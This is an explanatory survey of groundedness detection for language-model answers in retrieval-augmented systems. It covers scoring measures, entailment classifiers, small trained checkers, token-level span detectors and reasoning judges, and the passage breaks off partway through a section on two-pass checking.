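# Groundedness detection for language-model outputs: judges that reason, judges that do not, and their calibration across domains

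## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded, and how is a detector scored?

Groundedness detection means automatically checking a language model's answer against the documents it should be based on. The detector, often called a judge, is usually a language model too. It reads the documents and the answer and returns a verdict of grounded or ungrounded, often based on a numerical score. Some detectors return little else, while others write out steps of reasoning or explain what they flagged, which takes longer and costs more. Detectors are typically used to check customer-service chatbots, document summaries, and assistants for medical or financial staff.

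Most of these applications rely on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out private files. In a RAG system, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, and the software inserts them into the model's prompt as the source. The model then writes its answer, usually under an instruction to rely on that source. Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators found ungrounded content in 43.1 percent of nearly 18,000 answers that six models had written from supplied material. All six models date from 2023, so the figure is not a guide to current systems.

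A claim is grounded if the source supports it, and ungrounded if the source contradicts it or does not contain it. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for the company's own detector, gives the example of a source that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 and an answer that dates it to 1065, which the detector should flag. If the source had a misprint and read 1065, the detector should accept an answer of 1065 and flag 1066, even though 1066 is the correct date.

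Definitions of groundedness vary slightly between papers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes the same distinction between correctness and groundedness, but also accepts a "verifiable external reference" as grounds for a claim, while the stricter definition accepts only the supplied source. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that a grounded answer can be incomplete, staying within its source but omitting half of what the user asked for. It also notes that an answer can match the reference answer and still add unsupported claims.

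### Contradictions and additions

An answer can depart from its source by contradicting it or by adding to it. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a news item reporting that Apple shares hit record highs on strong international sales. The claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the item. The claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped drive the rise is an addition, which may well be true but can't be verified from the item. Researchers often call the contradiction an "intrinsic" hallucination and the addition an "extrinsic" one. *HalluGuard* gives both the same label, as most detectors do, because either makes a claim ungrounded.

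Niu and colleagues separate conflicts with the source from additions to it, and divide each into evident and subtle cases. A wrong number is an evident conflict, and a substituted word that shifts the meaning is a subtle one. Invented details are evident additions, while inferences and sentiments that go beyond the text are subtle additions. Some of their decisions are debatable. When a restaurant's record didn't mention credit cards but the answer stated that the restaurant took them, the annotators marked the statement as a hallucination even if it was probably true. They did the same when a model treated an empty field as a "no". They also tagged these cases separately so that a more lenient user could leave them out, which seems sensible because a restaurant guide and a hospital don't need the same rule.

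The distinction matters even when the verdict is the same, because a detector can be good at finding one kind and miss most of the other. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tested a method on RAGTruth that compares a model's internal representations of the answer with those of the source. The method found 76 percent of the text in evident additions and 83 percent in subtle ones, but only 16 percent in evident contradictions and 18 percent in subtle ones. The paper conjectures that added material has representations unlike anything in the source, whereas a contradiction presumably reuses much of the source's vocabulary. This weakness would hardly show in an overall score for the question-answering part of the corpus, where contradictions make up less than 8 percent of the ungrounded text, but in the summaries they make up about a third.

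### Answers, claims and spans

A detector can judge a whole answer, each claim in it, or a span, which is the exact stretch of words at fault. A whole answer usually counts as ungrounded if annotators marked even one span in it, as in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

Under that rule, longer answers are less likely to count as grounded. If 92 percent of claims are supported and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has only a 43 percent chance of being fully grounded. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* compared four memory systems for AI agents. The system with the lowest share of supported claims, 89.6 percent, came second when the count included only the core claims that make up the final answer. Another system, with 92.5 percent of its claims supported, came last on the core claims.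 The paper also attributes part of the improvement in whole-answer groundedness to differences in verbosity.

Evaluators must choose what counts as one claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checking models, treats each sentence as a claim. One of its examples is a sentence saying that some airlines regard weather and labor problems as beyond their control, but that experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts. The source supports only three of them, because the expert in the transcript disputes only the point about labor, so the whole sentence is unsupported.

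Smaller units give more useful information, but people agree on them less. Two annotators independently labelled every RAGTruth response, and they agreed 91.8 percent of the time at the response level and 78.8 percent at the span level. A difference of a point or two between detectors at the span level therefore deserves some caution, because the human labels are uncertain by much more than that.

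### Microsoft's two modes, and two meanings of "reasoning"

Microsoft sells a groundedness detector with two modes as part of Azure AI Content Safety, its cloud moderation service. Non-Reasoning mode is fast and returns a binary result, and Microsoft recommends it for live applications. Reasoning mode also explains the flagged segments, and Microsoft recommends it for development and debugging. A separate setting adapts the detector to medical or generic text.

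The difference in output is a little smaller than this suggests. In Microsoft's *Quickstart*, written for the September 2024 preview of the interface, the fast mode also returns the offending text and a number between 0 and 1. This number is the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, not the probability that the verdict is right. Switching on reasoning adds a "reason" field to the response. In the sample, a user asks what a bank employee earns, and the answer gives 12 an hour where the source gives 10. The explanation is that the source does not mention 12 an hour, and the claim is classed as "neutral", in effect an addition. Most readers would see a contradiction, but the verdict is the same.

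Detection and explanation use different models. When Microsoft launched the feature, the company blogger kenarcher (2024) described the detector as a custom language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text entails a claim, refutes it or is neutral towards it. The explanations come from a general-purpose model that the customer must supply and pay for. The *Quickstart* accepts only the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's retirement schedule gave October 1, 2026 as the end date for both and lists GPT-5.1 as the general replacement. Anyone who wants explanations now will need to check with Microsoft which model the service accepts.

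Long documents may not fit in a single call to the service. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a call can take up to 55,000 characters of source, or roughly nine thousand words, and up to 7,500 characters of answer and question. The question must have at least three words. The detector works only in English, handles up to 50 requests a second, and is still labeled "preview".

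Microsoft uses the word "reasoning" differently from how researchers generally use it. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Steps that a judge writes out before its verdict therefore help produce the verdict and can change it. An explanation written after the verdict can't change it, though it may still be useful to a reader.

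Azure's Reasoning mode belongs to the second kind, at least as Microsoft has described it. According to a post on the company's blog, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), the service first identifies ungrounded segments and then generates an explanation of why it flagged them. If the service still works in that order, switching reasoning on should not change the verdicts.

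HalluGuard, a small model built for company use, has both kinds in one system. In its "think" mode, it writes out intermediate steps, classifies the claim, and then adds a justification that cites the document. In its "no-think" mode, it skips the intermediate steps and outputs its answer directly. HalluGuard without thinking is therefore closer to Azure with reasoning than the names suggest. From here on, "reasoning judge" means a detector that writes its steps before the verdict, and "rationale" means the explanation that accompanies a verdict.

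Experiments on judges of general answer quality suggest that the order has practical effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared asking judges for a detailed explanation before the verdict with asking for the verdict alone. Without the explanation, results generally got worse on the easier of its two test sets. On the harder set, weaker models often got substantially worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared critiques placed before and after the verdict, and putting the verdict first had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The text of a critique written after the verdict cannot affect it, but the request for a critique is in the prompt from the start and can affect the decision, as can any training on that format.

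### The measures

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are ungrounded, a base rate of 5 percent. It flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity, the share of ungrounded answers that it flags, is 0.80. (Papers also call this recall or the detection rate.) It wrongly flags 95 of the 950 grounded answers and lets the other 855 through, so its specificity, the share of grounded answers that it lets through, is 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.85.

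This seemingly good detector has raised 135 flags, and only 40 of them are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore 30 percent, so a reviewer working through the flagged answers will find that most of them are grounded. If 30 percent of all answers were ungrounded, the same detector would catch 240 of them and raise 70 false alarms, and its precision would be 77 percent.

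| Measure | What it gives | 5% ungrounded | 30% ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ungrounded answers flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of grounded answers let through | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 30% | 77% |
| Plain accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 89.5% | 87% |
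| Residual error | Share of unflagged answers that are ungrounded | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when ungrounded answers are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate in the first case, better than the detector in the table, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. As ungrounded answers become more common, precision rises, so a flag is more trustworthy, but the residual error in the last row also rises, so the absence of a flag is less reassuring.

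In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*:

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an answer is ungrounded multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity). Here the ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. At a base rate of 5 percent, the odds that an answer is ungrounded are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flag is right are 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 percent. For half the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 19, which at the same sensitivity requires a specificity of about 96 percent.

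Real base rates vary enough to change a detector's precision substantially. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports rates from 4.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 51.2 percent for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. If the example detector kept the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its precision would be 27 percent on GPT-4 and 89 percent on Llama-2-7B. Figures from live systems are harder to find. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates a rate of 21.9 percent for a deployed financial service in Korea. Assessors marked 960 of 2,265 responses as errors of some kind, and experts inspected 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimate assumes that the same share of the uninspected errors were hallucinations. At that rate, the example detector's precision would be 69 percent.

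Precision can be very low when the base rate is low. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied models that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine, a related task in which precision depends on the base rate in the same way. At a base rate of 2 percent, only 4.0 percent of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were right. This implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. Models that flagged more readily caught at least 89 percent of the fabrications, but their precision was below 3 percent.

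A detector can also have low precision because it is too strict for the text it checks. *HalluDetect* (2025) ran two existing detectors on the answers of a legal chatbot. LettuceDetect had 97 percent recall and 31 percent precision, and HHEM 2.1 had 98 percent recall and 28 percent precision. The paper attributes the low precision to suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks in the chatbot's replies, which the detectors flagged as hallucinations. High recall alone does not show that a detector works well, since flagging every answer gives 100 percent recall and precision equal to the base rate.

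Balanced accuracy hides differences between sensitivity and specificity, so it isn't enough to choose between detectors. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.71 scores 85 percent, and so does one with the two figures reversed. If 5 percent of answers are ungrounded, the first has a precision of 15 percent and the second 79 percent. But the second misses 29 percent of the ungrounded answers, compared with 1 percent for the first.

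Unlike all the measures so far, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ungrounded answer scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three ungrounded answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two grounded ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The ungrounded answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether, for example, about 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are ungrounded.

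Papers differ in which class they call positive, so readers need to check this before comparing published figures. Here a positive is an ungrounded answer, but many papers do the reverse, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. *MiniCheck* labels supported claims 1 and unsupported claims 0, and its score rises with support. Under that convention, the example detector would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. With 5 percent of answers ungrounded, its precision would be 99 percent instead of 30 percent, even though its verdicts are the same. Balanced accuracy doesn't change under the swap, and neither does AUROC if the scores are also reversed. A paper's wording does not always match its labels. *MiniCheck*'s introduction calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct, which makes sense only if a false positive is a supported claim wrongly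 flagged, the opposite of what its labels imply.

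## How does a detector decide without writing out its reasoning?

A non-reasoning judge reads the source and the answer and outputs a number without writing out any steps. Many of these judges are encoders, small neural networks that read a whole passage at once and classify it. Others are ordinary language models that stop after generating one word. The designs differ mainly in their training data and in how much text they compare at a time.

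### Entailment classifiers

Some detectors, including Microsoft's at its launch, are models trained for natural language inference. Such a model can miss an unsupported sentence when it judges whether the whole document entails the whole answer. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence news summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. An inference model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When the researchers compared the texts sentence by sentence, the last sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence of the article. They attribute the problem to the training data, which consist mostly of pairs of single sentences.

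Their method became the template for later detectors. The software splits the source into chunks, scores each claim against each chunk, keeps the best score for each claim, and combines the claims into one figure for the answer. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that items can go back within 30 days and that the blue kettle ships free. The source has three chunks, and the classifier gives these (invented) probabilities of support:

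| Chunk of the source | "You have 30 days to return an item" | "The blue kettle ships free" |
|---|---|---|
| Orders over $50 ship free | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The blue kettle costs $65 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Customers can return items within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Both claims are grounded, but the claim about the kettle needs two chunks, and the classifier receives only one at a time. If the software takes the minimum over the claims, the answer's support is 0.22 and its score is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags the answer. If the software takes the mean, the support is about 0.60 and the score about 0.40, so the answer passes.

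The mean gives the right verdict here only by luck. If the kettle cost $35, the claim about free shipping would be ungrounded, but the numbers in the table would hardly change because neither chunk alone determines whether the claim is grounded. The mean would still pass the answer, and the minimum would flag it at either price.

Scoring an answer by its minimum claim score fits the usual rule that one ungrounded claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. But Laban and colleagues got better results with the mean, which had a balanced accuracy of 72.1 percent across six sets of news summaries, against 68.8 percent for the minimum. One likely reason is that, under the minimum, a single mistakenly low score gets a grounded answer flagged. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of grounded claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 40 percent of fully grounded answers that have ten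 claims. However, the summaries in the test usually had three sentences or fewer, which suits the mean. In a longer answer, the mean can hide an ungrounded claim. If nine claims have support of 0.97 and one has 0.03, the mean is still 0.88.

As a compromise, *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) flags an answer when more than a chosen share of its parts are ungrounded. Setting the share to zero gives the strict rule, which flags an answer for a single ungrounded part, while a higher setting allows some ungrounded parts.

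Chunk size also matters. With an inference model trained on one standard dataset, Laban and colleagues got 56.4 percent balanced accuracy on undivided texts, 70.3 percent on single sentences, and 71.2 percent when they compared each summary sentence with two source sentences at a time. After further training on fact-checking data, the model scored 72.1 percent on both undivided texts and single sentences, so better training data can remove much of the need for splitting. AlignScore, a 2023 successor trained on data from seven language tasks, uses much larger chunks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into pieces of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), takes the score of the best-matching piece for each sentence of the answer, and averages those scores. Chunks of that size would solve the kettle problem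 if the price and the shipping rule were in neighbouring paragraphs, but not if they were ten pages apart.

Some systems truncate the source instead of splitting it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an entailment model only 400 words of the source, because the model accepts at most 512 tokens. The model will classify any claim as ungrounded if its support lies in the discarded part.

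Hu and colleagues bring scattered evidence together in a more promising way. They trace which passages most influenced each part of the answer as the model generated it, then give those passages jointly to a fine-tuned version of AlignScore. In the example, the classifier could receive the price and the shipping rule together if the chatbot had used both. The tracing requires access to the generator's internal computations, so it doesn't work with models available only through a company's interface.

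### Small models trained for the task

Few claims in entailment data require several facts from several sentences to verify. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate such claims, and trained small models on them.

Their first method starts from a claim written by a person. An invented example is "Ana cycles to work in the tallest building in town". GPT-3.5 splits this claim into two facts, that Ana cycles to work and that she works in the tallest building in town. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only together. For the second fact, these might be "Ana works in Marsh Tower" and "Marsh Tower is the tallest building in town". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all four sentences but does not state the two facts. The document and the claim form one training example labeled "supported".

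To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of its sentences, such as the one about the tower's height. The researchers keep the new document only if GPT-4 confirms, in a separate check, that the remaining sentences no longer establish the fact. The new document still mentions Ana, her bicycle and Marsh Tower, so it shares most of its words with the old one. It also still supports the shorter claim "Ana cycles to work", which becomes another training example. Because the same document supports one claim but not a slightly longer one, a model that judged by topic or shared vocabulary would often get one of them wrong. To do well in training, a model has to check each fact.

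The second method starts from real documents, so that the model doesn't learn only from GPT-4's prose. The researchers divide a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. They delete sentences from each part one at a time and check which facts in its summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two parts, which may support some of its facts in different words.

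The two methods yielded only 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model trained on these and 21,000 difficult entailment examples, 35,000 in total, whereas AlignScore used 4.7 million. On ten datasets, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the MiniCheck model reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 70.4 for AlignScore, 67.9 for the simpler version of SummaC, and 75.3 for GPT-4. These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 has long since been superseded, but they show how much the choice of training examples matters. There is also some evidence that the model learned to check facts individually, because splitting claims into facts beforehand lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points but raised AlignScore's by 1.1.

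MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and counts it as supported if any single document supports it. It can therefore miss support that is split across documents, as when a claim depends on prices in one file and shipping rules in another. Joining the documents into one input would help, but the researchers saw no need for it in their datasets, which they acknowledge do not require evidence from widely separated passages or several documents.

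HHEM, from the search company Vectara, is another widely used small model. Its open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, dates from August 2024 and uses a smaller model from the same family as the best MiniCheck model. Comparisons published in 2026 still used it as a baseline.

### Marking the ungrounded words

A token classifier gives each token of the answer its own probability of being ungrounded, whereas the designs so far score whole claims. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained the ModernBERT encoder to do this using the human annotations in RAGTruth. In their setup, the model reads the source, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, so most sources need no chunking. Each answer token has a training label of 0 (supported) or 1 (ungrounded), and training ignores the model's output on the source and question. In use, the software joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities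 above 0.5 into a span.

In one RAGTruth example, the source describes the third quartile as splitting off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer has "highest 75%". The annotators marked only those two words. Marked spans are typically short, with a median of five tokens in RAGTruth according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. Ungrounded tokens also tend to be consecutive, since the next token is ungrounded 90 percent of the time after an ungrounded token, compared with 0.6 percent after a grounded one. A detector can therefore discard isolated flags and fill small gaps, and Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) include a smoothing step in *CORTEX* to do this.

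Kovács and Recski report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For whole answers in RAGTruth, their larger LettuceDetect model had an F1 of 79 percent, with precision of 80 and recall of 78. GPT-4-turbo, prompted without special training, had higher recall, at 98 percent, but its precision was only 47 percent. Finding the exact words is harder, and LettuceDetect's F1 for spans was 59 percent. Its F1 for whole answers also varied by task, with 89 percent on descriptions written from business records and 60 percent on news summaries.

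A larger problem is that the model does much worse away from RAGTruth. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, ran several detectors on four sets of questions and answers. They also tested their own design, a small classifier that reads the internal states of a language model and trains together with it. The figures are AUROC for whole answers:

| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
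|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.92 (training data from same set) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| RAGognizer | 0.87 | 0.95 (training data from same set) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

LettuceDetect is far ahead of MiniCheck on RAGTruth but well behind it on RAGognize, so someone who saw only one of these results could easily pick the wrong detector. RAGognizer holds up better on unfamiliar data, but its result on its own dataset, RAGognize, calls for some caution because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the data and one person checked 100 of the labels.

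The second version of LettuceDetect, released in June 2026 as *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, was trained on broader data than the first, covering software code, the output of programming tools, and prose in 14 languages. It is a small language model that copies out the ungrounded spans and labels the type of each error, whereas the first version was a token classifier. Because it writes no reasoning by default, it still counts as a non-reasoning judge. Its F1 for whole answers in RAGTruth is 82 percent, slightly higher than the first version's. The developers also offer an encoder-only alternative that needs less computation, in which one model finds the spans and a second, KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head*, labels the error. Given a correctly located span, the second model chooses the correct one of three broad error categories 82 percent of the time. Other researchers are extending the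 original approach to smaller languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Icelandic and Danish, using a language model to generate the erroneous answers for training.

### The probability of "yes"

A general language model can also serve as a non-reasoning judge. The prompt contains the source, the answer and a question, and asks for "yes" or "no". Before the model outputs its first token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these probabilities into a score, so the model never needs to write a second token.

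IBM's Granite Guardian, a family of models that screen for harmful content and ungrounded answers, decides without writing out its reasoning. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the prompt used in the first release. The prompt tells the model to act as a safety agent, gives it the source and the answer, defines the risk as ungrounded claims, and asks whether the answer is "harmful" under that definition. "Yes" therefore means the answer is ungrounded, though it is easy to read it as the opposite.

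The model might spread its probability over "Yes", "yes" and other variants, so the software looks at the 20 most likely first tokens and adds up the probabilities of all those that contain "yes" in any capitalization. It does the same for "no". With *Y* and *N* for the two sums:

score = *Y* / (*Y* + *N*)

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.08 and "YES" 0.03, while "No" has 0.30 and "no" 0.03. Then *Y* is 0.66, *N* is 0.33, and the score is 0.67. The formula ignores the remaining 0.01, which belongs to other tokens. The score lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that two thirds of the answers with this score are ungrounded.

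Padhi and colleagues fine-tuned their models for this question instead of relying on the prompt alone. For groundedness, they used existing entailment data and two collections of questions with documents, for which a language model wrote plausible wrong answers. In one example, the document describes an American singer who is well known in Britain, and the wrong answer is that she is British. They prompted the model to think step by step when writing these answers, so written reasoning was used to create the training data even though the finished detector doesn't produce any. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.85 on groundedness benchmarks covering summaries, dialogue and paraphrases.

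A model without such training depends more on the wording of the question. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) tried 20 prompts for each of two kinds of task on three of Meta's Llama models. Accuracy varied greatly with the prompt, especially for the smaller models. First-token scoring also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

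### A check before the answer exists

Abbes and colleagues check whether a document contains enough information to answer a question before any model writes an answer. The purpose is to avoid generating answers that the document can't support. This is a different task from checking a written answer, although the study's title suggests that small encoders can replace large models as groundedness detectors. If a customer asks whether the blue kettle ships free, the right result is "answerable", but the chatbot could still wrongly say that shipping costs $10, and this check would not catch the error.

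On that task, RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019, reached 90.2 percent accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages and 88.5 percent on questions about news after fine-tuning. GPT-4o, with only a prompt, reached 95.5 and 98.1 percent. On a set of biomedical documents, the best encoder nearly matched GPT-4o, with 75.9 percent against 76.1. According to the paper, encoders use up to 1,000 times fewer resources per check. Its table of computation shows a smaller saving against the largest Llama model tested, about 15 times for RoBERTa-large and 50 times for the smallest encoder. The researchers did not test questions that require combining several documents.

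### Strengths and weaknesses

All these detectors are faster than a judge that writes out its steps. Kovács and Recski report 30 to 60 answers a second on a single graphics processor. An encoder also gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, because it does not sample words at random. Most of the designs produce a continuous score, so the user can adjust the threshold. In the *MiniCheck* tests, however, most detectors gave scores close to 0 or 1, and small changes to the threshold had little effect. The second version of LettuceDetect lists spans without probabilities, so the user has no threshold to adjust.

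Small detectors also seem to judge answers against the source even when it conflicts with common knowledge, as with the misprinted date for the Battle of Hastings. Ridder and colleagues tested detectors on answers to questions about well-known subjects, using sources that contradicted what language models had learned. MiniCheck-7B had an AUROC of 0.95 and HHEM-2.1-Open 0.93, only slightly below their results when the source agreed with common knowledge.

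A detector that relies on matching words can miss errors in how an answer connects facts from the source. Padhi and colleagues give an example in which the source says that a film was first shown on July 16, 1964, and mentions elsewhere that the man who showed it was born on December 24, 1922. The answer says that he first showed the film on December 24, 1922. The detector would accept this answer because every part of it appears in the source.

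The opposite error occurs when a good answer has to use words that are not in the source. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), the paper behind the second LettuceDetect, tested detectors on answers from AI coding agents, where a correct repair to a program usually contains new code. MiniCheck-7B flagged every answer. According to *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, HHEM-2.1 and a 2026 version of Granite Guardian had balanced accuracies of 50 and 54 percent, about the same as guessing. Two general models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters also did no better than chance, so the failure isn't limited to small models. The new LettuceDetect, with 2 billion parameters and training on code, reached an F1 of 84 percent for whole answers. MiniCheck's F1 was 67 percent, which is what a detector gets by flagging everything when half the answers are ungrounded.

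Arithmetic and longer chains of inference are probably harder to fix with training data. If a source lists quarterly sales of 12, 15, 11 and 14 million and the answer gives a total of 52 million, the claim is grounded, but 52 doesn't appear in the source. A non-reasoning judge must add the figures within a fixed number of internal layers, with nowhere to write a subtotal. Large models can often manage a sum this short, but small encoders have much less capacity for it, and MiniCheck's training method teaches them to combine statements but not to calculate. None of the benchmarks above has a separate score for arithmetic, so a good average on them is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a page of accounts.

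## How does a detector that reasons first reach its verdict?

Most reasoning judges follow roughly the same procedure. The judge splits the answer into claims, finds the source passages that bear on each claim, compares the claim with them, and labels it as supported, contradicted or missing from the source. It then combines the labels, usually by the strict rule that flags an answer if any claim is ungrounded.

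Suppose the shop with the blue kettle also has a membership scheme. According to its documents, the kettle costs $65, members get 30 percent off kettles, orders of more than $50 after discounts ship free, and customers can return items within 30 days. A member asks about buying one kettle. The chatbot replies that it will cost $45.50, that it ships free, and that the member has 30 days to return it. A reasoning judge might write:

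1. Claim: the kettle costs a member $45.50. The list price is $65 and members get 30 percent off. 30 percent of 65 is 19.50, and 65 − 19.50 = 45.50. Supported.
2. Claim: the order ships free. Free shipping requires more than $50 after discounts. This order comes to $45.50. Contradicted.
3. Claim: the member has 30 days to return it. The returns policy gives 30 days. Supported.
4. Verdict: ungrounded, because of claim 2.

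To find the error, the judge has to work out the discounted price and then compare it with the limit. A detector that relied on matching words could easily reject the correct price, because "$45.50" appears nowhere in the source, and accept the false shipping claim, because the source mentions free shipping. The reasoning judge has already written down the discounted price when it reaches the shipping claim, so it only has to compare two numbers.

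The judge can also make mistakes in its written steps. If it leaves out "after discounts" when it restates the shipping rule, it will compare $65 with $50 and pass the answer, and its steps will look as orderly as correct ones. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues analysed the mistakes of existing reasoning detectors and found that wrong verdicts were strongly associated with reasoning not explicitly based on evidence from the source. This doesn't show that the poor reasoning caused the mistakes, because a hard case could produce both.

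### Prompting, training and switching

The simplest way to get a reasoning judge is to ask a general model to write out its reasoning before its verdict. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The model receives a document and a summary of it, and must write numbered reasoning steps and then list the ungrounded spans, leaving the list empty if there are none.

Prompting a small model to reason may do little to improve its detection. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, to find the ungrounded spans in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 16.0 percent without written steps and 16.2 percent with them. They then sampled up to 100 outputs for each answer and kept the one that best matched the human labels. As the number of samples grew, the best outputs with written steps scored well above the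 best without them. This method can't serve as a detector, because choosing the best output requires knowing the right answer. But the result suggests that the model can sometimes reason its way to the right spans, and that training might make it do so more often.

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, so a person or another model must first write the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This method needs only the correct verdicts or spans, not example reasoning.

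Some models can answer with or without reasoning. Qwen3-8B, which Su and colleagues also tested, has both modes in one set of weights, as HalluGuard does. Qwen3-8B's developers trained it on examples of both kinds. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section into the prompt, and the model goes straight to its answer. An operator could run one such model in its faster, non-reasoning mode on all traffic and turn on reasoning for doubtful cases. Researchers can also compare the two modes without the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between separate models.

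### What the instructions count as grounded

A prompt also has to define what counts as grounded, and the definition can change many verdicts. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that answer questions about audio clips. Its judge is a text model that reads a written description of the clip. Many of the questions contain a false premise, such as asking which violin technique a pianist uses in a solo recording.

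For each question, a language model drafted a rubric describing what would make a response hallucinated or grounded. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and revised the rubrics where the two disagreed. In their example, a rubric that requires the response to correct the question's false premise would reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", which a person would consider grounded. The revised rubric would also accept admitted uncertainty. The judge's prompt includes six human-labelled responses, three grounded and three hallucinated. For questions about outside facts, the judge can also search the web for missing evidence, but it still needs the rubric and examples to decide whether an admission of uncertainty counts as grounded.

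Soi and colleagues then applied the judge to responses from two earlier audio benchmarks, which score whether an answer is correct. The original scorers reported much higher hallucination rates than human annotators did, partly because the scorers penalized admissions of uncertainty and incomplete but supported answers. The new judge's rates were close to the human ones. Matching overall rates is weaker evidence than agreeing on each response, and a rubric may help a judge of text more or less than it helps a judge of audio models. Still, an operator with a text chatbot must also decide whether to count replies such as "I can't find the price" as hallucinations.

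### Checking a long source in two passes

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice to catch evidence scattered over a long source. A language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, first splits each sentence of the answer into self-contained claims. It doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.

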